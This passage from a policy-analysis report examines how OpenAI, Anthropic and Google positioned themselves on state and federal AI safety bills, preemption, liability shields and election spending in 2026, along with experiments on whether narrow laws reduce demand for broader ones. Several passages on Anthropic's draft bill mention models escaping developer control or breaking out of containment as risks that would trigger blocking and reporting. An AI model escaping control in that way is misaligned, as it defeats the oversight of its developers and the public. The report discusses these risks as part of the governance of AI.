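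Of the four bills, only SB 1119 clearly put expensive duties on a company like OpenAI, and it is a narrow harm law. SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which Newsom signed, prepare for outside assessment more than they impose it. Their deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029, and neither contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. OpenAI announced its support only after all four bills had passed the legislature, so it could not have changed any legislator's vote, though it might have influenced the governor. As with AB 3211, it is hard to say what the company conceded.

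The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI asked for things a rich developer already does and a smaller competitor would have to build a department to match. This is the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Lehane asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers, and the FRONTIER Act's audit tier starts at $1 billion of development spending. The argument could still apply to a company that has just crossed the $1 billion threshold. It doesn't explain the timing of OpenAI's request, because OpenAI was already much richer than most of its competitors when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

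### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their systems from hacking others (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

The accord came after both the threat of regulation and the evidence had grown, so its timing doesn't show which of them prompted it. It also doesn't fit Maxwell and colleagues' model of self-restraint well, because the companies can abandon it without legal penalty. Companies that disagreed about binding rules all signed it, probably because it required little of them and the president had asked. Signing it may therefore reveal little about a company's position on regulation.

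Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Rozen reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that was spending millions to elect members of Congress who opposed restrictions on AI. Praising regulation in public while opposing a law through another organisation is what strategic support would look like. But the Brockmans gave the money personally, and because the group dates from 2025, their donation may reflect what they thought before the breach. A donation made after the accord would be stronger evidence.

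### After the November elections

The 2026 midterm elections offer a useful test of whether company positions move with the threat of regulation, because they suddenly changed that threat without changing how dangerous any model was. Broockman's study of Medicare uses the 1964 election in the same way.

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The incoming majority planned stricter rules than the old one. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says these include independent audits before a model's release and a federal right to sue developers for harm their systems cause. It also notes that Trump could veto such bills and that most would need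 60 votes in the Senate. The potential cost of new laws to AI companies had risen more than the chance of those laws passing soon.

OpenAI responded to the election within days. On election night Altman posted that the need to keep people in control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The next day Lehane published an agenda for the 2028 presidential election. According to Jolyen (2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*), it included enforceable safety standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. On 5 November the company promised to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure of future data centres that it owns and operates, and to limit its secrecy agreements with local officials (Gil, *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*).

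The promises about data centres are the best sign that OpenAI adjusts to politics. Voters had just approved local restrictions on data centres, while the reasons for a company to pay its own electricity costs had not changed between 2 and 5 November. OpenAI must have prepared these documents before the vote, but people in Washington already expected a harsher climate for AI companies. Its position on frontier rules shifted less, because Lehane had already written in September about deciding when development should stop. The timing also fits Culpepper's argument about public attention, since the campaign had made AI prominent as well as changing who would write the laws.

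Trahan then outlined a stricter version of the federal bill on 19 November. It would allow stronger state laws to remain in force and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text.

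The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December. At a public discussion on 1 December, neither a Utah legislator nor the director of EPIC expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, expected some federal action. He still wanted one national approach and said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure.

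Press accounts of Trahan's revision do not mention a position from any major developer. OpenAI's eventual response should be more informative than its September statements, because the bill has become more burdensome for developers while the threat of regulation has grown. If the added burden matters most to OpenAI, it should become less favorable to the bill. If it fears the new Congress more, it should remain favorable or offer more concessions.

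### Narrow laws over the same period

Companies kept supporting narrow laws after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the threat of frontier-model rules fell. YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES Act in 2025, and Google and Meta continued to support the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If these companies had backed deepfake laws mainly to keep frontier rules away, the veto gave them less reason to continue. But they may have expected Wiener to try again, as he soon did, so this is not a strict test of that motive.

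OpenAI also kept supporting narrow laws after it began to accept frontier rules. In September 2026 it endorsed the child-safety bill SB 1119 on the same day as the two bills on assessing frontier AI, and Lehane's November agenda included safeguards for children who use AI companions. A company that had offered narrow laws as a substitute for frontier rules would gain little from supporting more of them once it stopped resisting those rules. But child safety is popular in its own right, and OpenAI had already built stronger default protections into its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Public attention and low added costs could therefore explain its support for SB 1119 regardless of what happened to the frontier bills.

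## Which companies break ranks and what they ask in return

In 2026 the large developers all faced the same Congress and the same voters, but they disagreed about particular bills. The threat of regulation can't easily explain these disagreements, though differences in compliance costs might. If they do, the companies with the lowest costs should have supported the bills. The theory of preemptive accommodation predicts that a company that concedes a rule will want a limit on further regulation in return.

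### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 resembles the frontier laws in California and New York but adds an outside audit. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Developers must publish and follow a safety framework. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

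OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said that the requirements matched what leading developers already did voluntarily, according to a news story reposted on SoylentNews. He thought the law still mattered because it set a baseline for every leading developer. Large companies may benefit from rules that they can easily meet and smaller companies can't, according to the same story.

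Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, similarly called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But a start-up with no lawyers is unlikely to reach the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so the law could burden a competitor only after it had become a large company.

Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed SB 315. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, objected to exposing sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The group may not have been speaking for Google. If it was, the cost of an annual audit is a poor explanation for the difference between Google's position and Anthropic's, because Google can afford one at least as easily.

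### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts proposal also divided OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 the state Senate considered an economic development bill with a frontier rule. The first version would only have set up a commission to consider outside audits and other matters, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senators then adopted an amendment requiring outside audits, and the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) announced the bill's passage on 23 July.

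*Senate No. 3224* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate's text of the amendment, would require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models they had released and any substantially more capable ones they were using internally, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Developers would also have to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, much as in Illinois.

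The new element is an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would see unredacted documents and have access to the developer's most capable models. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, including any increase from a model's ability to automate AI research, say whether they disagreed with the developer's own report, and publish their findings. A developer could pay its evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. The state Attorney General would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications.

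Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI.

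OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. But the amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews might still cause delay by taking up safety staff's time, or by making it embarrassing to release a model that an evaluator had just criticised.

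OpenAI's position was consistent. Eight days before the amendment passed, it had asked for mandatory audits but warned states against highly technical reviews. Capture theory can explain the distinction, because an auditor in Illinois checks a company against a framework the company wrote, while an evaluator in Massachusetts would judge the danger independently. But OpenAI could also have believed that states lacked the expertise for technical reviews, as it had argued since 2024.

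The House and Governor Maura Healey had not agreed to the evaluations when Ryan wrote in August. Legislators were still negotiating the economic development bill in mid-November, with a deadline of 5 January 2027, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Anthropic's praise had therefore not yet led to any burden on the company.

### Costs, size and open models

| Developer | Illinois audits | Massachusetts evaluations | Existing practice | Open-weight releases |
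|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Publishes a safety framework and has worked with outside evaluators | None of its Claude models |
| OpenAI | Supported | Opposed | Publishes a safety framework | Some smaller models |
| Google | No position of its own found; a trade group it belongs to was opposed | Opposed | Publishes a safety framework | The smaller Gemma models |

Company size does not explain the split. An evaluation would take a smaller share of Google's revenue than of Anthropic's, so Google should have objected less.

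Open-weight releases don't explain much either. A company built around open release might fear an evaluator's warnings more than other companies would, because a warning is less useful once a model's weights are public. But OpenAI and Anthropic both make most of their money from closed models, and the Massachusetts proposal concerns frontier models, not the smaller ones that OpenAI and Google give away.

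The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's existing practices may have put it closer to meeting the Massachusetts requirements than its competitors were. But a slight advantage would fall short of the factor of two in Kennard's model of adjustment costs. Evaluations are also mostly a fixed cost, which would help Anthropic only if it drove out a competitor, and three or four evaluations a year are unlikely to drive out OpenAI or Google.

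A more plausible advantage for Anthropic is reputation. Public reports by independent evaluators would let customers compare developers, so a company that expected to do well would want every developer evaluated. Anthropic could benefit a lot from such comparisons because it has always presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety.

The other reading is that Anthropic believes frontier models are dangerous and wants somebody to check them, including its own. In favour of this reading, Anthropic has sometimes taken positions that made it enemies. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in May 2025 the company was lobbying Congress to reject a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. This angered White House officials, and the bill would have spared Anthropic from state laws as well.

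Both readings predict that Anthropic would praise the Massachusetts proposal, so its praise isn't evidence for one over the other. Better evidence would come from cases where a company that cared about safety would give up something a purely commercial one would want.

### A shield against liability

One such case is SB 3444, another Illinois bill from 2026, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed. It would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for catastrophic harm, even if they had been careless, provided they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

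In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the developer's expected liability was $10 million a year. If victims could prove intent or recklessness in one such case out of ten, the shield would reduce that liability to $1 million a year, while the expected damage would stay at $100 million a year. The developer would then have even less financial reason to prevent the disaster.

The bill is a good example of a company accepting a modest duty in return for a limit on a much larger one. OpenAI already published safety reports, so the duty would have added little to what it was doing. However, OpenAI later supported SB 315, which includes audit requirements and civil penalties. If it would accept disclosure only in return for such a limit, we might have expected it to oppose that bill.

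Anthropic's opposition is harder to explain by self-interest, since the shield would have covered Anthropic too. Self-interest could still explain it if liability grows with the use of a model. Liability would then work like a cost per unit, and a developer would want to keep it if its competitor's expected liability was more than twice its own. Anthropic may think its models are that much safer, but it would be risking its own money on its safety work.

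The position also matches the shared liability that Anthropic proposed to California in July 2024. The company kept this position for nearly two years while the threat of regulation fell and rose again, which is better evidence of conviction than its praise for the Massachusetts proposal.

### One national rule in place of many

Companies have asked for limits on state law more often than for limits on liability. In a 1985 article on the history of American environmental law, E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explained why an industry might ask Congress to regulate it. Carmakers had resisted federal emissions standards until states began to write their own. They then preferred one national standard to state standards that could differ and grow stricter. Congress provided for national standards in 1965, and in 1967 it barred every state except California from setting its own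 for new cars.

J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman applied similar reasoning to climate policy in 2007, when state rules on greenhouse gases gave companies a reason to want a federal law. In this strategy, called defensive federal preemption, an industry accepts a national rule to escape many state ones.

Suppose four states are each considering a different AI law. Each law would cost a developer $10 million a year and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the developer expects to pay $20 million a year. It would support a national rule that cost $15 million a year and preempted the state laws. Without preemption, it would expect to pay $35 million a year under the national and state laws combined, so it would oppose the same rule.

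The four states could also copy one another, in which case complying with all of their laws might cost only $12 million in total. The developer's expected cost would then be about $11 million, and it would prefer state laws to the national rule.

OpenAI has sought both federal preemption of state AI laws and state laws that resemble each other. In March 2025, it and Google each asked the Trump administration to support preemption. OpenAI proposed replacing the state laws with voluntary cooperation with the federal government, without a binding national rule. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state laws that July, OpenAI began to support similar laws across states. It told Illinois legislators that SB 315 would help create a national standard, and it wanted other states to pass similar laws. Fowler said of Massachusetts that inconsistency only causes confusion and doesn't mean more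 safety.

State legislators also give companies a reason to seek a federal law. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that he would not have sponsored the bill if the federal government had acted. A company that wanted to stop bills like his could reasonably conclude that it needed Congress to act.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI was making a strategic concession. It had said in 2024 that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level, and a company that sincerely believed this would also ask for preemption. A better test is how strong a national rule the company demands before it will support overriding state laws. OpenAI demanded very little in 2025, but by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory rules.

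Anthropic set a higher condition for limiting states' authority, a strong federal law. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company called in 2025 for federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, but supported SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes the company as writing in June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Four months later, a leak showed the federal law it was prepared to propose.

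### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. It would also let the government block a model, which none of the state laws on audits and disclosure did.

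Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

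The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The department's petition would presumably be almost entirely about that harm, but the wording still favours the developer. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without going to court first.

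The preemption clause would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim, it would displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety. It would presumably also have displaced the Massachusetts evaluations, which Anthropic had praised that summer. Massachusetts would have had its Attorney General write standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

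The clause would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. By October, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law.

Not all of the criticism was hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, includes Bullock's view that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock thought the draft was better than that act on evaluators' access to information. He also suggested that someone who took safety seriously might limit the government's powers if they expected a president to use them against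 a company he disliked.

Anthropic had reason to expect that. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. A clause that prevented every other agency from suspending a model would have been very valuable to the company. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Self-protection explains the court requirement well, but it is a weaker explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, since the department could have licensed evaluators without gaining any power to stop a model.

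Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi quotes at length. He said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and made these points about its main clauses:

- **Preemption:** any override of state safety laws should be narrow, and Anthropic would rewrite the clause to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.
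- **Blocking models:** courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power.
- **Thresholds:** the figures came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **Recent incidents:** the draft already let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and required developers to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. Anthropic would propose stricter rules on incidents and evaluators.

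*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough". The promised changes would address some of the strongest objections. If states could set standards for evaluators, for instance, part of the Massachusetts proposal might survive. But Anthropic promised the changes only after the leak, so they are weaker evidence of its preferences than the draft is.

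Cimino gave another reason for the preemption clause. He said some members of Congress had deep reservations about any law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. If so, the clause was partly a concession to win their votes, not just something Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied that the concession was too large, because the elections were likely to produce a Congress that would not insist on preemption. He saw the draft as an attempt to get preemption through while Republicans still held both chambers.

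Preemptive accommodation predicts this timing, since a company should want a moderate law passed before a stricter Congress arrives. But Anthropic had been promoting the ideas behind the draft since June, before the breach at Hugging Face, so it did not invent them in response to the campaign. The draft also went further, particularly on internal use, than a company would need to if it only wanted to limit regulation. Anthropic's conduct is best explained by a mixture of conviction and fear of what this particular government would do to it.

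### What the money supported

Companies spend little on letters and draft bills but millions on lobbying and election campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that lobbying hit a record in 2025, when spending on AI issues reached $130 million, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own records in the first quarter of 2026. Larger companies still had more lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 63 lobbyists working on AI issues for Microsoft in 2025, 55 for Meta and 45 for Google, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 30 clients. These lobbyists also worked on other subjects, and the count does not show what they asked for.

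Election spending is easier to interpret because two networks of political groups took opposite sides. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors including Marc Andreessen, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
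| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Record of its candidates | 41 of 48 won, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 won |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The fight over Bores is better evidence. He wrote New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI came to support, yet a group funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress. He lost the primary in June. Brockman gave his own money, and the group had other donors, so this doesn't show that OpenAI secretly opposed the law. But legislators elsewhere probably noticed that writing a similar law could bring the same opposition.

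Public First's spending fits Anthropic's public support for state laws better. It helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the US House. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Congress should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. So in October Anthropic was circulating a bill that would have overridden SB 53 while a group it funded was supporting Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Anthropic may have seen no contradiction if it thought the federal bill was strong enough to replace SB 53, but its critics disputed that it was.

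Both networks became more cautious as voters turned against AI. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race (a little less than the figures in the table imply). By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

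Donors pulled back too. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the elections, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million in September, the month OpenAI called for binding rules. That brings his spending closer to his company's public position. Culpepper's argument about public attention would also predict his withdrawal, since opposing regulation had become unpopular and candidates had less use for the industry's help.

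The retreat was partial. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

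## Whether narrow laws reduce demand for broader ones

A company that has helped pass a narrow law usually can't undo it. Backing the law as a concession makes sense only if the law reduces public demand for stricter regulation, or if the company at least believes it will. The best experiments on whether concessions reduce that demand are about environmental policy, and the best evidence of what companies believe comes from the tobacco industry's internal papers.

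### Voluntary measures on six environmental issues

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies can prevent a law by regulating themselves. Fairly modest voluntary steps made all three groups less supportive of strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

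For each of the six issues in their questions, Malhotra and colleagues paired a possible government rule with a weak ("shallow") and a strong ("deep") voluntary step (*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018).

| Issue | Government rule | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20 percent of the waters where the tuna live | No fishing in 40 percent |
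| Car fuel efficiency | At least 60 miles per gallon for all new cars by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30 percent recycled content | 70 percent |
| Wind turbines near birds at risk | Ban | 25 percent fewer bird deaths | 60 percent fewer |

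People first said whether they wanted the government rule, without hearing about any voluntary step. They then read that either all or half of the companies had taken the shallow or the deep step, and answered again. They answered a third time after the number of companies was switched from all to half, or from half to all. Such studies often compare different people, but this one also used each person's first answer as a baseline.

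The two groups of activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The table shows the change in their support for government rules on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the averages for the first, second and third issues that people saw.

| Voluntary step | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
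|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, shallow | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the companies, deep | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, shallow | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

These effects are large for people who care enough about the environment to join a group or sign a petition. The shallow step had more than half the effect of the deep one, so an industry that could agree on a small concession had little reason to offer a larger one.

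The near-zero results for half the industry depend partly on the order of the questions. Audubon affiliates who had first read about the whole industry taking part were unimpressed when they then read about only half taking part. Among those who read about half the industry first, support for regulation fell by 6 points after the deep step and 3 after the shallow one. Real voters are more likely to hear about a few companies' promises without a better offer to compare them with.

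The other samples were 1,708 American adults and two groups of government officials, one of 923 and one of 608. The officials' answers matter most for preemptive accommodation because officials can decide whether a bill passes. But only about 9 percent of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and about 6 percent of those invited to the second. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government, which does not decide whether the United States bans an insecticide. Federal, state and local officials did respond similarly, at least in the first survey.

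Few researchers have studied whether narrow laws reduce demand for broader ones. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private governance changes what voters want, and calls Malhotra and colleagues' research a notable exception.

### From voluntary measures to endorsed laws

The experiments apply more directly to AI companies' voluntary promises than to their endorsements of laws. The closest match is the White House accord of September 2026, which was modest and included most of the leading American developers. If AI worked like the environmental issues in the experiments, the accord should have reduced demand for binding rules. Five weeks later, voters elected a Congress whose new majority planned stricter rules. The accord did not end the demand, though it could have reduced it somewhat.

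A narrow harm law should reduce demand for broader laws more than a voluntary promise does because it binds every company it covers, and participation by the whole industry made the greatest difference in the experiments. But it should also be less effective because it addresses a different problem from the broader law, whereas every voluntary step in the experiments addressed the same problem as the government rule. Fishing in fewer waters protects tuna, as a ban is meant to, but a deepfake law does nothing about catastrophic risks. The nearest match is genetically modified food, where companies offered labels and the government rule was a ban, but even those measures concerned the same food. The averages combine all six issues, so they don't show how well labels worked on their own.

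People in the experiments also read that companies had acted voluntarily, which might suggest that the industry could be trusted to handle the problem. But when Congress passes a deepfake law, legislators take the credit, and few voters will know which companies supported it. The law might convince voters that the government has AI under control, or that governments can regulate AI without disaster and should do more of it.

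The respondents also heard nothing from critics, who in a real debate would tell them that the tuna companies had given up fishing in the waters where they caught the least.

### A mild policy and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran experiments closer to the case of two government measures. They asked people about a $40-per-ton carbon tax and a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. It would cost people almost nothing but cut emissions far less than the tax.

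In the first two experiments, some people could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge, so a drop in support for the tax suggests that the nudge made the tax seem less necessary. Later experiments also varied which policy people considered first.

| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
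|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Third experiment, with the renewable-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Third experiment, with a retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Fourth experiment, nudge considered first | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, nudge considered first | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment, nudge considered first | 70% | 60% |

In the second experiment, support fell by about 8 points whether or not the researchers emphasised the tax's cost, but neither fall was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The drop in the last experiment narrowly missed that threshold. When the researchers combined their climate experiments, the effect was clear but moderate, at 0.3 of a standard deviation.

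The effect also appeared among policy graduates, despite their expertise. More than half of them said they had held a job in which they influenced policy. The graduates rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the carbon tax.

The most important result for AI is that the retirement-savings policy did not reduce support for the carbon tax. People apparently felt less need for the tax only when the mild policy addressed the same problem, so reluctance to pass two policies at once does not explain the effect. A deepfake law should therefore reduce support for a frontier rule among voters who think of "AI" as one problem, but not among those who see fake images and dangerous models as separate problems.

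Similarity can also have the opposite effect. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews evidence that people who take one environmental action are more willing to take a second if the two are very similar. In one experiment it cites, promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund, an environmental cause that has little else in common with recycling.

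This may fit with the retirement result. A mild measure could reduce support for a stronger one most when people put both in the same category but don't see them as parts of the same effort. That is a guess based on climate research, but deepfake laws and frontier rules fit the description fairly well.

Raimi also notes that the effect, which researchers call crowding out, is often small and that better information can prevent it. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's last experiment supports her. Support for the tax was 72 percent among people told that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions, compared with 60 percent among those not told. Support for the nudge did not fall. Whenever a politician cites a deepfake law as proof of action, campaigners for frontier rules could likewise point out that it does not cover catastrophic risks, without having to oppose the law.

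### Contrary results

Other experiments have found no crowding out. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed people in Iran and Australia different mixes of lifestyle changes and government policies, then asked them how much they supported government action on climate change. The first experiment included 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, and the second included about 625 members of the Australian public.

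Support for government policies stayed about the same whichever mixture people had seen. The second experiment was designed to make crowding out as likely as possible. One group saw only lifestyle changes and another saw only government policies, all about energy. Participants still thought individual action could replace government policy only to a moderate degree.

These results conflict with *Costly Distractions*, in which Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic reforms compete for limited attention. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, people in those experiments who had seen individual solutions then proposed more of them, held individuals more responsible and thought systemic measures less effective. Ghasemi and colleagues list further studies on both sides. In one, by Sparkman and others, recalling past environmental actions lowered support for a carbon tax,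 but the effect reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values.

The results may differ because Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a list of ideas, whereas Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked them to decide what a government should introduce. A legislator considering a mild bill and a strong one faces the second task. Most voters face neither, since they might see one headline about a deepfake law and forget it by the time someone asks them about frontier models. Narrow AI laws could therefore reduce support for broader ones, but endorsing a narrow law would be an unreliable way for a company to bring that about.

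### What is known about AI

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on AI regulation, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell one random group that Congress had passed a deepfake law, a second about a law unrelated to AI, and a third that Congress had passed the deepfake law and AI companies had endorsed it. They could then ask all three groups about mandatory safety tests for frontier models. Including the third group would separate the effect of the law from that of the endorsement.

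The closest research does not test whether narrow laws reduce demand for broader ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from current harms, not whether talk of current harms distracts them from catastrophe. It also measured worry rather than support for laws.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an experiment in seven countries to learn which features people want in AI regulation. Respondents generally preferred public rules to self-regulation by technology firms, but those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Respondents who thought AI was very risky were more likely to want it regulated. A narrow law could therefore reduce demand for regulation if it made AI seem safer, but the experiment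 did not test this because it did not tell any respondents that a law had passed.

Demand for strong AI rules was high in American polls in June 2026, about a year after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80 percent of the 1,690 adults surveyed wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65 percent to 22 percent. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and one of its questions described standards that would stop AI from creating bioweapons, which probably raised support for standards. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which gives the full results, also found that preemption of state AI laws was among the least popular ideas tested.

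These polls strongly suggest that the deepfake law had not satisfied the public. They can't rule out an effect, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without the law, and many respondents may never have heard of it.

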